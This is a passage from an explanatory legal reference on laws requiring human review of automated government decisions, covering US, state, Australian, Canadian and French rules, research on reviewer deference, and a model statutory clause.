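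Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements. The number of waivers they have granted is unconfirmed, as is whether the budget office has replaced the memorandum in 2026. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman count 2,133 publicly listed uses of AI across 41 federal agencies in the 2024 inventory, but without the number of waivers, outsiders cannot tell whether waivers are rare exceptions or a normal way to start using a system.

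A claimant cannot sue simply because an agency ignored the memorandum. It is an instruction from the President's budget office that binds agencies within the executive branch. The executive order behind it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A claimant could still rely on due process or a benefit statute, and might cite the memorandum as evidence of what careful agencies do. But if the budget office tolerates a breach, nobody outside the executive branch can demand human review based on the memorandum alone.

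It also matters who employs the reviewer. Since 1 January 2026, Medicare's WISeR programme has used AI to screen certain services that doctors order in six states. The programme's rules require a licensed clinician to review a request before a contractor refuses it on medical grounds. An opinion piece in The Contrarian, which is critical of the programme, reports that the contractors earn a share of the savings from their denials. A clinician with the right training can overrule the software, but their employer earns less each time they do.

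### State laws on human review

States run many of the programmes that make automated decisions about people, including Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment benefits. The Contrarian reports that Texas's automated eligibility system wrongly denied help to Robert Austin and his young daughter, who were living in a car in El Paso in December 2022. Each time Austin called, he could not reach anyone who could explain the decision. A memorandum on federal agencies' AI does not directly cover state systems like this one, but the Department of Health and Human Services has published a plan for AI in the state benefits it funds.

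As signed in December 2024, New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, came close to a general rule requiring human decisions. It barred state agencies from using automated systems without "meaningful human review" to deliver public assistance or in ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system and its limits, be trained in its use, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. The definition of this review did not mention how much time reviewers should have.

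The legislature amended the act within weeks, as it had agreed with the governor. The amended version appears to focus on disclosing automated tools used in employment decisions, keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems and protecting public employees' jobs. It seems to have dropped the general requirement of human review for benefits. A New York claimant probably cannot rely on the original definition, although drafters can still borrow it.

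**Montana.** A 2025 law, House Bill 178, limits how state and local government may use AI. If an AI system produces a recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, a person in an appropriate, responsible position must review it. That person must be able to reject or change the result. The law covers recommendations as well as decisions, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official adopt the software's advice. It sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, and a supervisor might argue that skimming a list of results is enough.

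Montana's rule is closer to Italy's than to anything in federal law, because both require a person to look at the result even if the citizen doesn't ask.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader and aimed mainly at businesses. It covered significant decisions in employment, lending, housing, essential government services and other fields. People who received an adverse decision were to get an explanation and a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date to June 2026.

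The Contrarian reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by one of Elon Musk's companies to strike down Colorado's act, and that the state "gutted" the act within weeks, before any court ruled. It attributes the change to the lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money. Both probably mattered, but the legislature had hesitated a year earlier, so federal pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is unconfirmed how much of the right to human review survives in the new version.

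The federal campaign against state AI laws had begun earlier. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman recount that in 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order said this legislation should not override state laws on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A state that requires human review only in its own agencies, as Montana does, is therefore less exposed than one that also regulates private companies.

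## Checking whether the signature means anything: evidence on human reviewers

A law can require a person to review each result, as Montana's does, but what that person does depends on how the agency organises the work. In one unusually well-documented example, Revenue NSW, the tax and debt agency of New South Wales, Australia, removed people from one kind of decision and later put an officer back. Lawyers then disagreed for years about whether the officer was deciding anything.

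### How Revenue NSW took money from bank accounts

If someone leaves a fine unpaid after at least three notices, Revenue NSW can make a garnishee order, which tells a third party, usually a bank, to hand over the person's money. The agency does not notify the person before or after making the order. According to *Annexure A* (2021), a case study by the NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the state's public bodies, people typically find out when money is missing from their account, and some found out at a shop checkout.

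From January 2016, software ran the whole process for orders to Australia's four largest banks. One program applied more than 130 rules to choose the next step against each person, and every night the system sent the banks a file of orders that no official had approved. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11. In 2018–19 it issued more than 1.6 million, against about 237,500 people. Orders far outnumbered people because the program tried one bank after another until it found an account.

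The state's Fines Act lets an authorised official make an order only if "satisfied" that the law allows enforcement. In 2020 the Ombudsman asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, whether the system complied. They could not identify any human decision-maker in the fully automated version, and concluded that it was unlawful because nobody had reached that state of mind.

### An officer and 27 traffic lights

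By then Revenue NSW had changed the process. Since March 2019, an officer had looked at a summary of each day's list with red and green lights, and approved the list if every light was green. Eleven lights showed whether everyone on the list met the conditions for an order, such as being an adult. Another sixteen showed whether anyone belonged to an excluded group, such as people who were bankrupt or in custody. The officer also received a spreadsheet of raw data.

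The program had already applied these criteria when it compiled the list, so the lights should always have been green. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), the report of a later investigation, says they almost always were. A red light meant that the program contained a coding error or that its rules did not match the summary's.

This check was real but narrow. On 23 March 2020 the program selected 7,386 debtors, and one light turned red because the list included a company that a different team should have handled. Staff removed the company from the list. The lights could not reveal errors in a debtor's record because they relied on the same data as the program. They also could not prevent a bank's later mistakes, such as taking money from a customer with the same name as the debtor, a mistake people had complained about.

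Emmett and Pulsford agreed that the new step solved one problem, because an authorised person now approved every order before it went out. They still doubted that the officer was exercising the power. In their view, an officer may consider many orders at once and even leave the files unread, but must first consider what kind of information the files contain and reasonably conclude that it would not change the result. They did not think it was enough to approve a list simply because the lights are green.

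For example, one of the lights showed whether 21 days had passed, but the barristers could not tell from the summary when that period began, or whether the officer knew. They accepted that the defect might not matter in law for most people on the lists, because the statute required some form of enforcement against them anyway. But the officer could still choose between taking money from a bank account, seizing property and registering a charge on land.

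Revenue NSW did not seek legal advice when it introduced the new step, because it believed the step removed any legal doubt. After the barristers gave their opinion, it revised the summary twice. By March 2022 the summary explained every light, and officers had to tick a box confirming they were satisfied that the law allowed enforcement.

Emmett, now working with another barrister, still thought in May 2023 that the process did not comply with the act. In August the state's Solicitor General disagreed. In the Solicitor General's view, the summary now gave officers the right question and the grounds for answering it, and a ticked box would be evidence that they had read and understood it. Anyone challenging an order would have to prove that the officer had not. The Solicitor General saw no fixed limit on how many orders an officer could consider at once, but warned that a court might find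 it artificial to claim that anyone could consider thousands of people together.

The NSW Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's opinion for the system as it had worked since March 2022. Use of the system before March 2019 had been contrary to law. For the three years in between, the Ombudsman found the agency's conduct "wrong" because the summary gave officers no clear and complete basis for a decision and did not properly record one. Revenue NSW insisted that its officers were trained and understood what they were approving. The Ombudsman had no direct evidence to contradict this, such as testimony from the officers, and made no finding on whether their decisions were lawful. Five legal opinions and two investigations had examined the form, but they established very little about how officers used it.

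Other changes probably helped debtors more than officer approval did. From August 2016, Revenue NSW told banks to leave a minimum amount in each account, initially $447.70. Requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 677 in 2017–18, before officers began approving lists. The effect of the approval is hard to measure because Revenue NSW suspended the system a year after introducing it.

Since September 2018 a machine-learning model has also excluded people who are likely to be vulnerable, for example because of mental illness or homelessness. One light shows whether anyone on the list has a score above the model's cut-off. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target and had not compared the model's results with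 its staff's assessments. An officer who relies on the light could not notice the decline, because the light can be green whether or not the model is accurate.

### How many seconds each case gets

A simple calculation shows whether individual review is even possible:

seconds per case = reviewers × hours each × 3,600 ÷ number of cases

The table applies it to the 7,386 debtors on the list of 23 March 2020. The staffing and hours are assumptions, and a full day is 7.5 hours.

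| Reviewers and time | Time for each person on the list |
|---|---|
| One officer for an hour | About half a second |
| One officer for a full day | 3.7 seconds |
| Ten officers for a full day | 37 seconds |
| 82 officers for a full day | Five minutes |

The calculation gives an upper limit on the time an official spends on each case. Nobody can review cases individually at four seconds each. Twenty minutes per case would make review possible but would not prove that it took place, because the official might spend most of that time on other work.

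A single officer could use the day better by reading 90 randomly chosen files for five minutes each. Suppose 2% of the orders are wrong, affecting about 148 people. A sample of 90 would include at least one wrong order about 84% of the time, so the officer would usually discover a problem and could hold back the whole list. But the sample would include, on average, fewer than two of those 148 people. Sampling, which Austria's new law requires, is a good way to test a system, but it does not give each person a reviewer, and an agency should not suggest that it does.

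### How often officials depart from the result

Another way to test human approval is to count how often officials change the computer's result. Poland's job centres provide the best-known figure. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how, from 2014 to 2019, the centres sorted unemployed people into three categories after a computer-based interview. According to GISWatch, each piece of information earned between 0 and 8 points, and the resulting category determined what help a person could apply for. The questions left little room for unusual circumstances. For example, people had to choose their main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22 answers.

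The official conducting the interview could change the category, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Officials had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react and tended to see the calculation as objective.

Those explanations matter because a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove deference. Careful officials would agree with the program about as often if it were right 99.4% of the time, although such accuracy is implausible for a short questionnaire about people's job prospects.

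The rate can also miss some of the officials' influence, because an official who disagrees with a likely result can change the answers that produce it. The NSW Ombudsman's *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) describes how officials using child-protection tools can enter information selectively to support a conclusion they have already reached. The records would then show that the official agreed with the computer, even though the official had determined the result.

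American judges have behaved differently from Polish officials. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied Kentucky after the state required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Their decisions changed markedly at first, but they gradually returned to their earlier habits. Judges have independence, high status and their own views about bail, whereas a job-centre official who disagrees with the system has much less protection. Frequent departures from the score do not prove that review is good, since a judge can ignore an accurate score as easily as a wrong one.

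### What experiments on reviewers have found

Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide what advice people see. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a decision about a teacher's employment. They saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that could cast doubt on it.

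In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. A reviewer who does this can make a program's results less fair by accepting the unfavourable ones for a disliked group and questioning them for everyone else.

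The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no special deference to the algorithm, but it found no selective adherence either. The timing may explain the difference. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly using a discriminatory risk model. Civil servants had good reason to be alert to discrimination at the time, and it is uncertain how long that alertness would last.

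These experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from an expert. People might defer too much to both, so the results don't rule out automation bias as a serious concern, although some people think they do.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair.

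The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch one tested whether people trust a computer more than an expert, while the European one tested whether they notice that a system treats groups differently. A pattern of discrimination may not be visible in any single case. A reviewer who sees a well-qualified man preferred to a well-qualified woman has no obvious error to correct, and would have to compare hundreds of recommendations to find the bias. Statistical testing of the whole system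 is much better suited to finding it.

Language models create a further difficulty because they supply arguments along with a result. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not.

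Consultants' work differs from caseworkers', and models have improved greatly since then. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of sound drafts may be less prepared for a wrong one. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a referee who first reads a persuasive draft may look for evidence that supports it. To guard against this, referees could note their own provisional view before they see the recommendation, although that would use up much of the time the state hopes to save.

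### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

Green makes two objections. The first is that the evidence suggests people cannot do the task these policies assign them, since reviewers struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. The second is that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the blame may fall on an official who had little real control.

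Revenue NSW's conduct in 2019 supports the second objection. It responded to doubts about the legality of its system by adding an officer, and treated that as a reason not to get legal advice. The officer's approval then became the main subject of the dispute, while the program continued to select thousands of people a day until the suspension. But the Ombudsman's scrutiny had also helped bring about the minimum balance and the exclusion of vulnerable people, so the focus on human involvement did not entirely draw attention away from the system itself.

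Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency proceeded. These requirements would have exposed the weakness of the traffic lights quite quickly, because a trial with a few deliberately incorrect files would have shown which errors an officer could detect. They would do less about a system that deteriorates after adoption, so the agency would have to repeat the tests.

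### When reviewers do catch errors

Green's first objection is too strong if it means that people generally cannot oversee algorithms. Some of the best evidence against that claim comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a program's risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores, which created a natural test of whether the screeners would notice.

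Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova analysed these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they could see when a score did not fit the caller's account or other records about the family.

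A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022), found that screeners also reduced racial disparities. It estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went on to investigation would have been 20 percentage points with the program alone, compared with 9 points with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were clearly not just confirming the score, though the smaller gap does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

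Unlike the Revenue NSW officer, the Allegheny screeners and the European reviewers who rejected most of the computer's matches of airline passengers looked at individual cases, had information beyond the computer's result, and could stop a case from going further. These conditions don't guarantee good decisions, but the contrast suggests that the poor results elsewhere come partly from how agencies design the work, not only from the limits of human attention.

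### Signs that approval is only nominal

An agency's records can show whether a reviewer had a realistic chance to disagree, even though outsiders can seldom tell what the reviewer was thinking.

The override rate, the share of the computer's results that officials change, is informative only alongside an estimate of how often the computer is wrong. Suppose officials change 50 of 10,000 results, and independent staff who recheck a random sample find that 4% of the original results were wrong. The computer then made about 400 errors, and the officials corrected at most one in eight. If the recheck had found an error rate of 0.6%, the same 50 changes could have corrected 50 of about 60 errors. The staff doing the recheck should not see the computer's result first, or they may repeat the officials' mistakes.

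A court or auditor should ask for the time of each approval, not just the average time per case, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide thousands of instant ones. Hundreds of approvals within a minute, or a burst just before a deadline, would be hard to reconcile with individual review. A short time is less suspicious if the question is simple. An official may need only ten seconds to check whether two photographs show the same number plate, but would need longer to decide whether a claimant had a good excuse.

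The reviewer needs information that the program did not have or might have misread, such as a letter from the claimant, and should be able to phone the claimant if the file is unclear. A reviewer working from a screen that repeats the program's criteria is mainly testing the software. System logs can show whether reviewers opened the underlying documents. If they almost never did, a ticked box declaring that they understood the case is weak evidence that they understood it.

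Some rules let a reviewer change a result only if the system malfunctioned. According to the NSW Ombudsman, section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a program's decision only if the program was not working correctly and the new decision is more favourable. A program that correctly applies an unsuitable rule is working as designed, so this power would not help the person affected.

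Even small penalties for disagreeing can influence reviewers. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a supervisor's consent, a reviewer with a daily quota has a reason to agree. An agency can reduce this pressure by requiring short reasons in both cases and auditing agreements as often as disagreements. It should also check whether reviewers who disagree often receive worse appraisals or lose their posts.

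The most direct test is to give reviewers cases with known errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. A benefits agency could add 50 invented files to a month's work, each with a mistake that a careful reader should find, and remove them before any decision took effect. If reviewers approved 45 of the 50, the agency would know that they were catching one such error in ten.

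## Ways around the requirement and how to draft against them

Testing reviewers only helps while the law still requires a reviewer. A government has at least seven ways to remove the reviewer, and the easiest need no vote in parliament. Drafters can address each one, but every fix takes time, requires staff or reduces accuracy.

### Keeping an official but moving the decision elsewhere

The easiest way around the requirement is to call the machine advisory. Germany's Section 35a, for example, covers only full automation, so an agency can escape it by adding an official. An agency may also mislabel its software without realizing it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, although in practice they were using it to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.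 A label can also become wrong over time. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that employees under work pressure may begin to treat a program's recommendations as decisions.

A statute can block this workaround by covering every system that contributes to a decision and requiring the official to record reasons based on the file, not just the program's result. If writing those reasons takes three minutes per decision, 10,000 decisions take 500 hours, including the time spent on cases the program got right.

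An agency can also turn discretion into fixed guidelines, which some German scholars accept as a basis for automation. Ferrari Zumbini explains that English courts, by contrast, may find that an authority has unlawfully "fettered" its discretion if it applies a rigid rule where Parliament wanted it to evaluate each case. According to Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026), Canadian courts also intervene when an authority applies an internal directive blindly to every case.

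A drafter can put the same principle in the statute by providing that a guideline never removes an official's discretion and that the official must consider any reason to depart from it. A café that falls just short of the town's three-metre pavement rule could then point out that its street is closed to traffic. This makes decisions less consistent, because two officials may respond differently to the same argument.

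A third way around the requirement is to approve the program instead of each case, as Austria's 2026 law shows. A statute can rule this out by requiring a separate decision on each file. At five minutes a file, an agency with 10,000 terminations a month would need 833 hours, or between five and six officials. The agency would still have to test the program for errors that affect every file. Few legislatures will pay for both checks everywhere, so it makes sense to reserve the individual check for decisions that can do serious harm.

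### Getting permission to leave the official out

Consent can lift the rule under Article 22 of the GDPR, and American courts accept some waivers of due process. A law requiring a human decision can adopt the safeguard suggested for American waivers, which is to count consent only after the person has seen the result and the reasons. Applicants who would accept a program's answer today then have to wait, unless the program may grant applications by itself.

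Agency waivers are harder to justify, particularly when the official who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI, as under the American memorandum M-25-21. In Canada, a department that wants an exception must apply to a government-wide review board, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This is better, but the board is still part of the executive. A stricter statute would have an independent body grant waivers, limit each one to a single system and a few months, and prevent it from taking effect until it is published.

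Suppose a food-safety office wants a program to suspend the licences of 300 shops that may have received contaminated milk. The office can't wait six weeks for permission. A 14-day emergency waiver would solve this problem, but a government could abuse it by declaring emergencies that do not exist.

A government can also get around the requirement by regulation. British ministers, for example, may pass regulations that define meaningful human involvement. FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* notes that the same power lets them add safeguards and specify measures that are not good enough. A drafter can separate these powers, so that a minister may raise the standard but only parliament may lower it. Parts of the statute will then become outdated. If software becomes very reliable at reading payslips, officials will have to keep checking payslips until parliament finds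 time to change the law.

Amending the statute is the hardest way around the requirement, although Australia's attribution clauses show that parliaments often do it with little debate. An ordinary statute cannot stop a later parliament from repealing it, but it can require any exception to name the section it departs from and to expire after a few years. A later parliament could ignore those conditions too. Even so, courts might read an unclear amendment as leaving the rule in place, and members would be more likely to notice what they were voting on.

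Only a constitutional rule is much stronger, but it makes mistakes hard to correct. If officials turned out to make more errors than the program, those errors would continue until a much larger majority agreed to change the rule.

### Who can lift the rule in five legal systems

| Legal system | Who can lift the rule | Procedure | A decision made in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Parliament; for bound decisions, sometimes a body with power to issue regulations or bylaws | A provision that permits automation; a statute if the decision involves discretion | Usually unlawful but valid; it stands if the error plainly did not affect the result |
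| Austria | Parliament; under the 2026 law, also the highest authority or, if it has not acted, the deciding authority | A statute or a regulation | No legal effect if no official approved it and no provision allowed automation |
| European Union | EU or national lawmakers; the person affected | A law with suitable safeguards; explicit consent | National law determines whether it is valid; a regulator can prohibit the processing |
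| Australia | Parliament, then the head of the agency | An attribution clause, then an internal arrangement | Without a clause, perhaps no decision at all; with one, open to challenge if nobody exercised a required discretion |
| United States | Congress for statutory signers; an agency's Chief AI Officer for the AI memorandum; only the person affected for due process | A statute; a written waiver; a voluntary and knowing agreement | A court can set aside a decision that violates a statute or due process; a breach of the memorandum alone gives the person no claim |

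A drafter could combine the German procedure, under which an agency cannot lift the requirement on its own, with the Austrian sanction, under which an unapproved decision has no effect.

### Canada: more human involvement where more is at stake

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the amount of human involvement on how much harm a system's decisions could do, rather than on discretion or the degree of automation. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that oversees departments' spending and administration.

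The directive applies to systems that about 97 federal institutions have developed or bought since April 2020. It covers any program that makes or assists an administrative decision, including one that only gives an officer a score or a summary, so an institution cannot avoid the directive by calling a program advisory. It leaves out programs that only do calculations or apply a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age of 18. The more worrying exclusions are for the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of its own statute, for national security systems, and for older systems, which stay outside the directive until a department significantly modifies them.

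Before using a system, the department answers 65 questions about its risks, which together carry up to 169 points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which the government updated in May 2026, turns the score into one of four levels:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effect of the decision | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | No |
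| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | No |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | Yes |

At the upper two levels, the department must also build in specific points for human intervention before the final decision. Under the 2023 text, the head of the department had to approve a Level III system before it went into operation, and the Treasury Board had to approve a Level IV system.

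Departments score themselves, which is the weak point. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation and data checks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision, even though the decision affects the person just as much.

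The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer. A department that does not know how its system affects disabled people may therefore get a lower level than one that has found a problem. A drafter who borrows this model should reverse that instruction and have someone outside the department check the score. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) moved towards such a check by asking peer reviewers to examine the questionnaire as well as the system.

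The same draft would have required people at Levels III and IV to review the system's results for accuracy and appropriateness, with the power to override them. Departments would also have had to record overrides, which would help auditors find reviewers who never disagree with the system. The government issued a new version of the directive in 2025, but whether it includes all of this wording is unconfirmed. Mabkhout reports that the 2025 version still requires a human final decision only at Levels III and IV and does not address automation bias.

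Compliance looks patchy. Mabkhout counts 32 published assessments, while a federal register lists more than 400 AI systems. Many of these are still under study or fall outside the directive, so the real gap is smaller, but it is hard to believe that only 32 needed an assessment. The Treasury Board could withhold money from a department that does not comply. The directive itself gives an affected person no remedy, though a court can still review the decision in their case.

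That could change if Canada moved the duties into a statute. The website Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the Treasury Board Secretariat consulted until 10 July 2026 on amending the Privacy Act to add obligations for automated decisions, and promised its findings for winter 2026–27.

### France: no sole reliance on a program that rewrites its own rules

French law lets authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, under conditions that concern what the authority can explain. A group of senators challenged the 2018 law that widened this power. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), a ruling of France's Constitutional Council, upheld it because of its safeguards:

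- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If secrecy rules prevent this, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as information about health.

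The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it applied the algorithm to them. In committee, Parliament's rapporteur added the duty to explain (Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL237*). The Council also concluded from this duty that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

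This still allows some machine learning. If developers train a model once and then freeze it, the model does not revise its rules while in use, and an authority can validate each new version. But the authority must still be able to explain the result to each person. If it uses a model to refuse a student a grant, telling the student that similar applicants are usually ineligible would hardly be enough. The French test is therefore stricter than Austria's informed forecast, and it reduces accuracy wherever a model that nobody can explain would make fewer mistakes than one that an official can explain.

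The French rule does not put a person in every case, however. An official has to take part only if the person appeals.

French agencies must disclose the use of an algorithm in every individual decision based on algorithmic processing, but a missing notice makes the decision void only if it was based on an algorithm alone. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed this limit, which is now law. An agency can therefore avoid both this sanction and the ban on self-learning systems by adding an official. A report on the government website Vie publique notes that researchers and courts have questioned how much the official really does in "partially automated" decisions.

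People may also struggle to use their right to an explanation, which the title of *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025) calls ineffective. When that study appeared, associations had a case before France's highest administrative court challenging the risk score that family-benefit funds give claimants. The outcome is unconfirmed, as is any change to the 2018 rules since 2025. The Constitutional Council still listed its ruling among its precedents on algorithms in a 2023 file (Conseil constitutionnel).

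### The case against strict rules

Requiring an official for every decision can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an office receives 6,000 applications for housing benefit a month, of which 4,500 clearly meet the conditions. Each file takes 20 minutes, and the office's ten officials have 1,500 hours a month between them, enough for 4,500 files. The backlog grows by 1,500 a month. After half a year, a new applicant waits two months for a decision, and applicants who cannot pay the rent in the meantime get no more help than those the office has refused.

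If a program grants the 4,500 clear cases, the same officials can spend an hour on each of the other 1,500. The applicants whose cases need judgement then get three times as much attention as before.

Officials are also inconsistent, as the study of American disability judges showed. A program gives the same result for the same entries, but this is an advantage only if its rule is right, and Robodebt consistently applied a wrong rule.

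Ferrari Zumbini thinks it wise to keep value judgements away from machines, but points out that a ban on automating discretion also rules out many possible uses in social policy and resource allocation. Conticelli reports that Italian administrative courts go further and treat the efficiency of algorithms as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration.

These are good arguments for automating approvals but much weaker ones for automating refusals and penalties, where a correct answer matters more to the person than a quick one.

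### How to spare favourable decisions

The simplest way to keep most of the speed is to let a program grant applications but not refuse them. If it cannot grant an application, it must pass the file to an official. The main risk is then to public money. If the program wrongly grants 2% of the 4,500 benefits, at €500 a month each, the state loses €45,000 a month on that group until someone finds the errors. Officials would have made some of those mistakes too, and checking regular samples can limit the loss.

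Some laws already treat adverse decisions differently from favourable ones. The UK's rule for police and other law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) as amended, covers a legal effect only if it is "adverse". That wording came fully into force on 5 February 2026, the same day as the general British rule that replaced Article 22 (Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*). In Canada, at the higher impact levels, departments must send people an explanation when they deny a benefit or service, but not when they grant one.

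A law that exempts favourable decisions from the requirement should define "favourable" carefully. A benefit of €300 for someone who asked for €400 is partly a refusal, so the exemption should cover only applications that the program grants in full. Even these decisions can harm other people. A workshop permit may harm the neighbours, and grants from a limited budget may use up the money before the last qualified applicant is reached.

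Unless the law limits recovery, the recipient of a mistaken grant may also unexpectedly have to repay it years later.

The remaining applications need a deadline. Without one, an office could grant the easy cases in seconds and leave the others in a queue, which amounts to refusing them without a decision. The official should also let applicants correct their entries. In Conticelli's example of the restaurant owner, the platform didn't allow corrections, so nobody would learn whether she had lost the bonus because of a typing error.

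### A model clause

The following clause, written for this reference, applies these choices. The amounts and periods are only suggestions.

> (1) Only an official may make a decision that refuses, reduces or ends a benefit or permission, demands money, imposes a penalty, or restricts a person's liberty or property. The same applies to an order to carry out an earlier decision.
>
> (2) The official must decide each case separately, after considering the person's statements and the documents used to produce any computer result. The official must have authority to reach a different result and must record reasons. The notice must identify the official and disclose the computer result.
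>
> (3) A program may grant an application in full if this harms nobody else's rights or chances. It must pass every other application to an official, who must decide within 30 days. The authority may not recover a payment that a program granted by mistake unless the recipient gave false information.
>
> (4) A program may demand a tax, fee or fixed penalty of up to €500. If the person objects within two months, the demand lapses and an official must decide the case afresh.
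>
> (5) Only an act of parliament that names this section may create an exception, which expires after three years. A person's consent does not create an exception.
>
> (6) A decision that breaches this section does not bind the person it concerns, but that person may rely on it. The authority must prove that it complied.
>
> (7) The person or the ombudsman may ask a court to enforce this section. The court may apply its ruling to every decision that the authority made in the same way.

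1. Which decisions does it cover? Subsection (1) covers adverse decisions and their execution, so an agency needs an official to end a benefit and again to seize money from a bank account. Subsection (4) exempts small demands because checking every parking fine would cost more than it saved. It does not exempt benefit debts, so a scheme like Robodebt would need an official for each one. Many income-tax bills exceed €500, and a legislature would probably want a separate exception for them.

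2. What must the person do? The official must consider the file and give reasons. A signature is not required, and would add little. The clause sets no minimum time because some cases are simple, but separate decisions with recorded reasons make it difficult to approve thousands of files in an afternoon.

3. Who can waive it? Only parliament can, and it must do so openly and renew the exception every three years. Applicants lose little by being unable to consent, because subsection (3) already allows a quick approval. There is no emergency waiver, so the office with the contaminated milk would need a power in its own statute.

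4. What happens on a breach? An unlawful termination does not bind the claimant, and the benefit continues. Someone in Joseph Pintarich's position could still hold the tax office to a letter that no official had read. This is a harsh sanction. A missing record could undo a correct decision, and the agency would have to keep paying until an official decided the case properly.

5. Who can enforce it? The ombudsman can sue without waiting for a claimant who has the money and the evidence to do so. The authority must produce its records, since the claimant cannot know what the official read. If the breach runs through 10,000 files, one ruling can cover them all.

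## Would a required signer stop a government that defies the courts?

Under the model clause, a court can rule that thousands of terminations are not binding, but the payments resume only if the agency obeys. A government could ignore the ruling and leave its software running. A required signer probably would not stop a government determined to defy the court in this way. Refusals by American officials in 2025 delayed the government by days or weeks and revealed a good deal about what it wanted to do.

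### The argument for keeping a signer

1. Courts have little force of their own, so their orders depend on officials who comply.
2. An unlawful policy has usually needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse.
3. Automation reduces the number of people needed.
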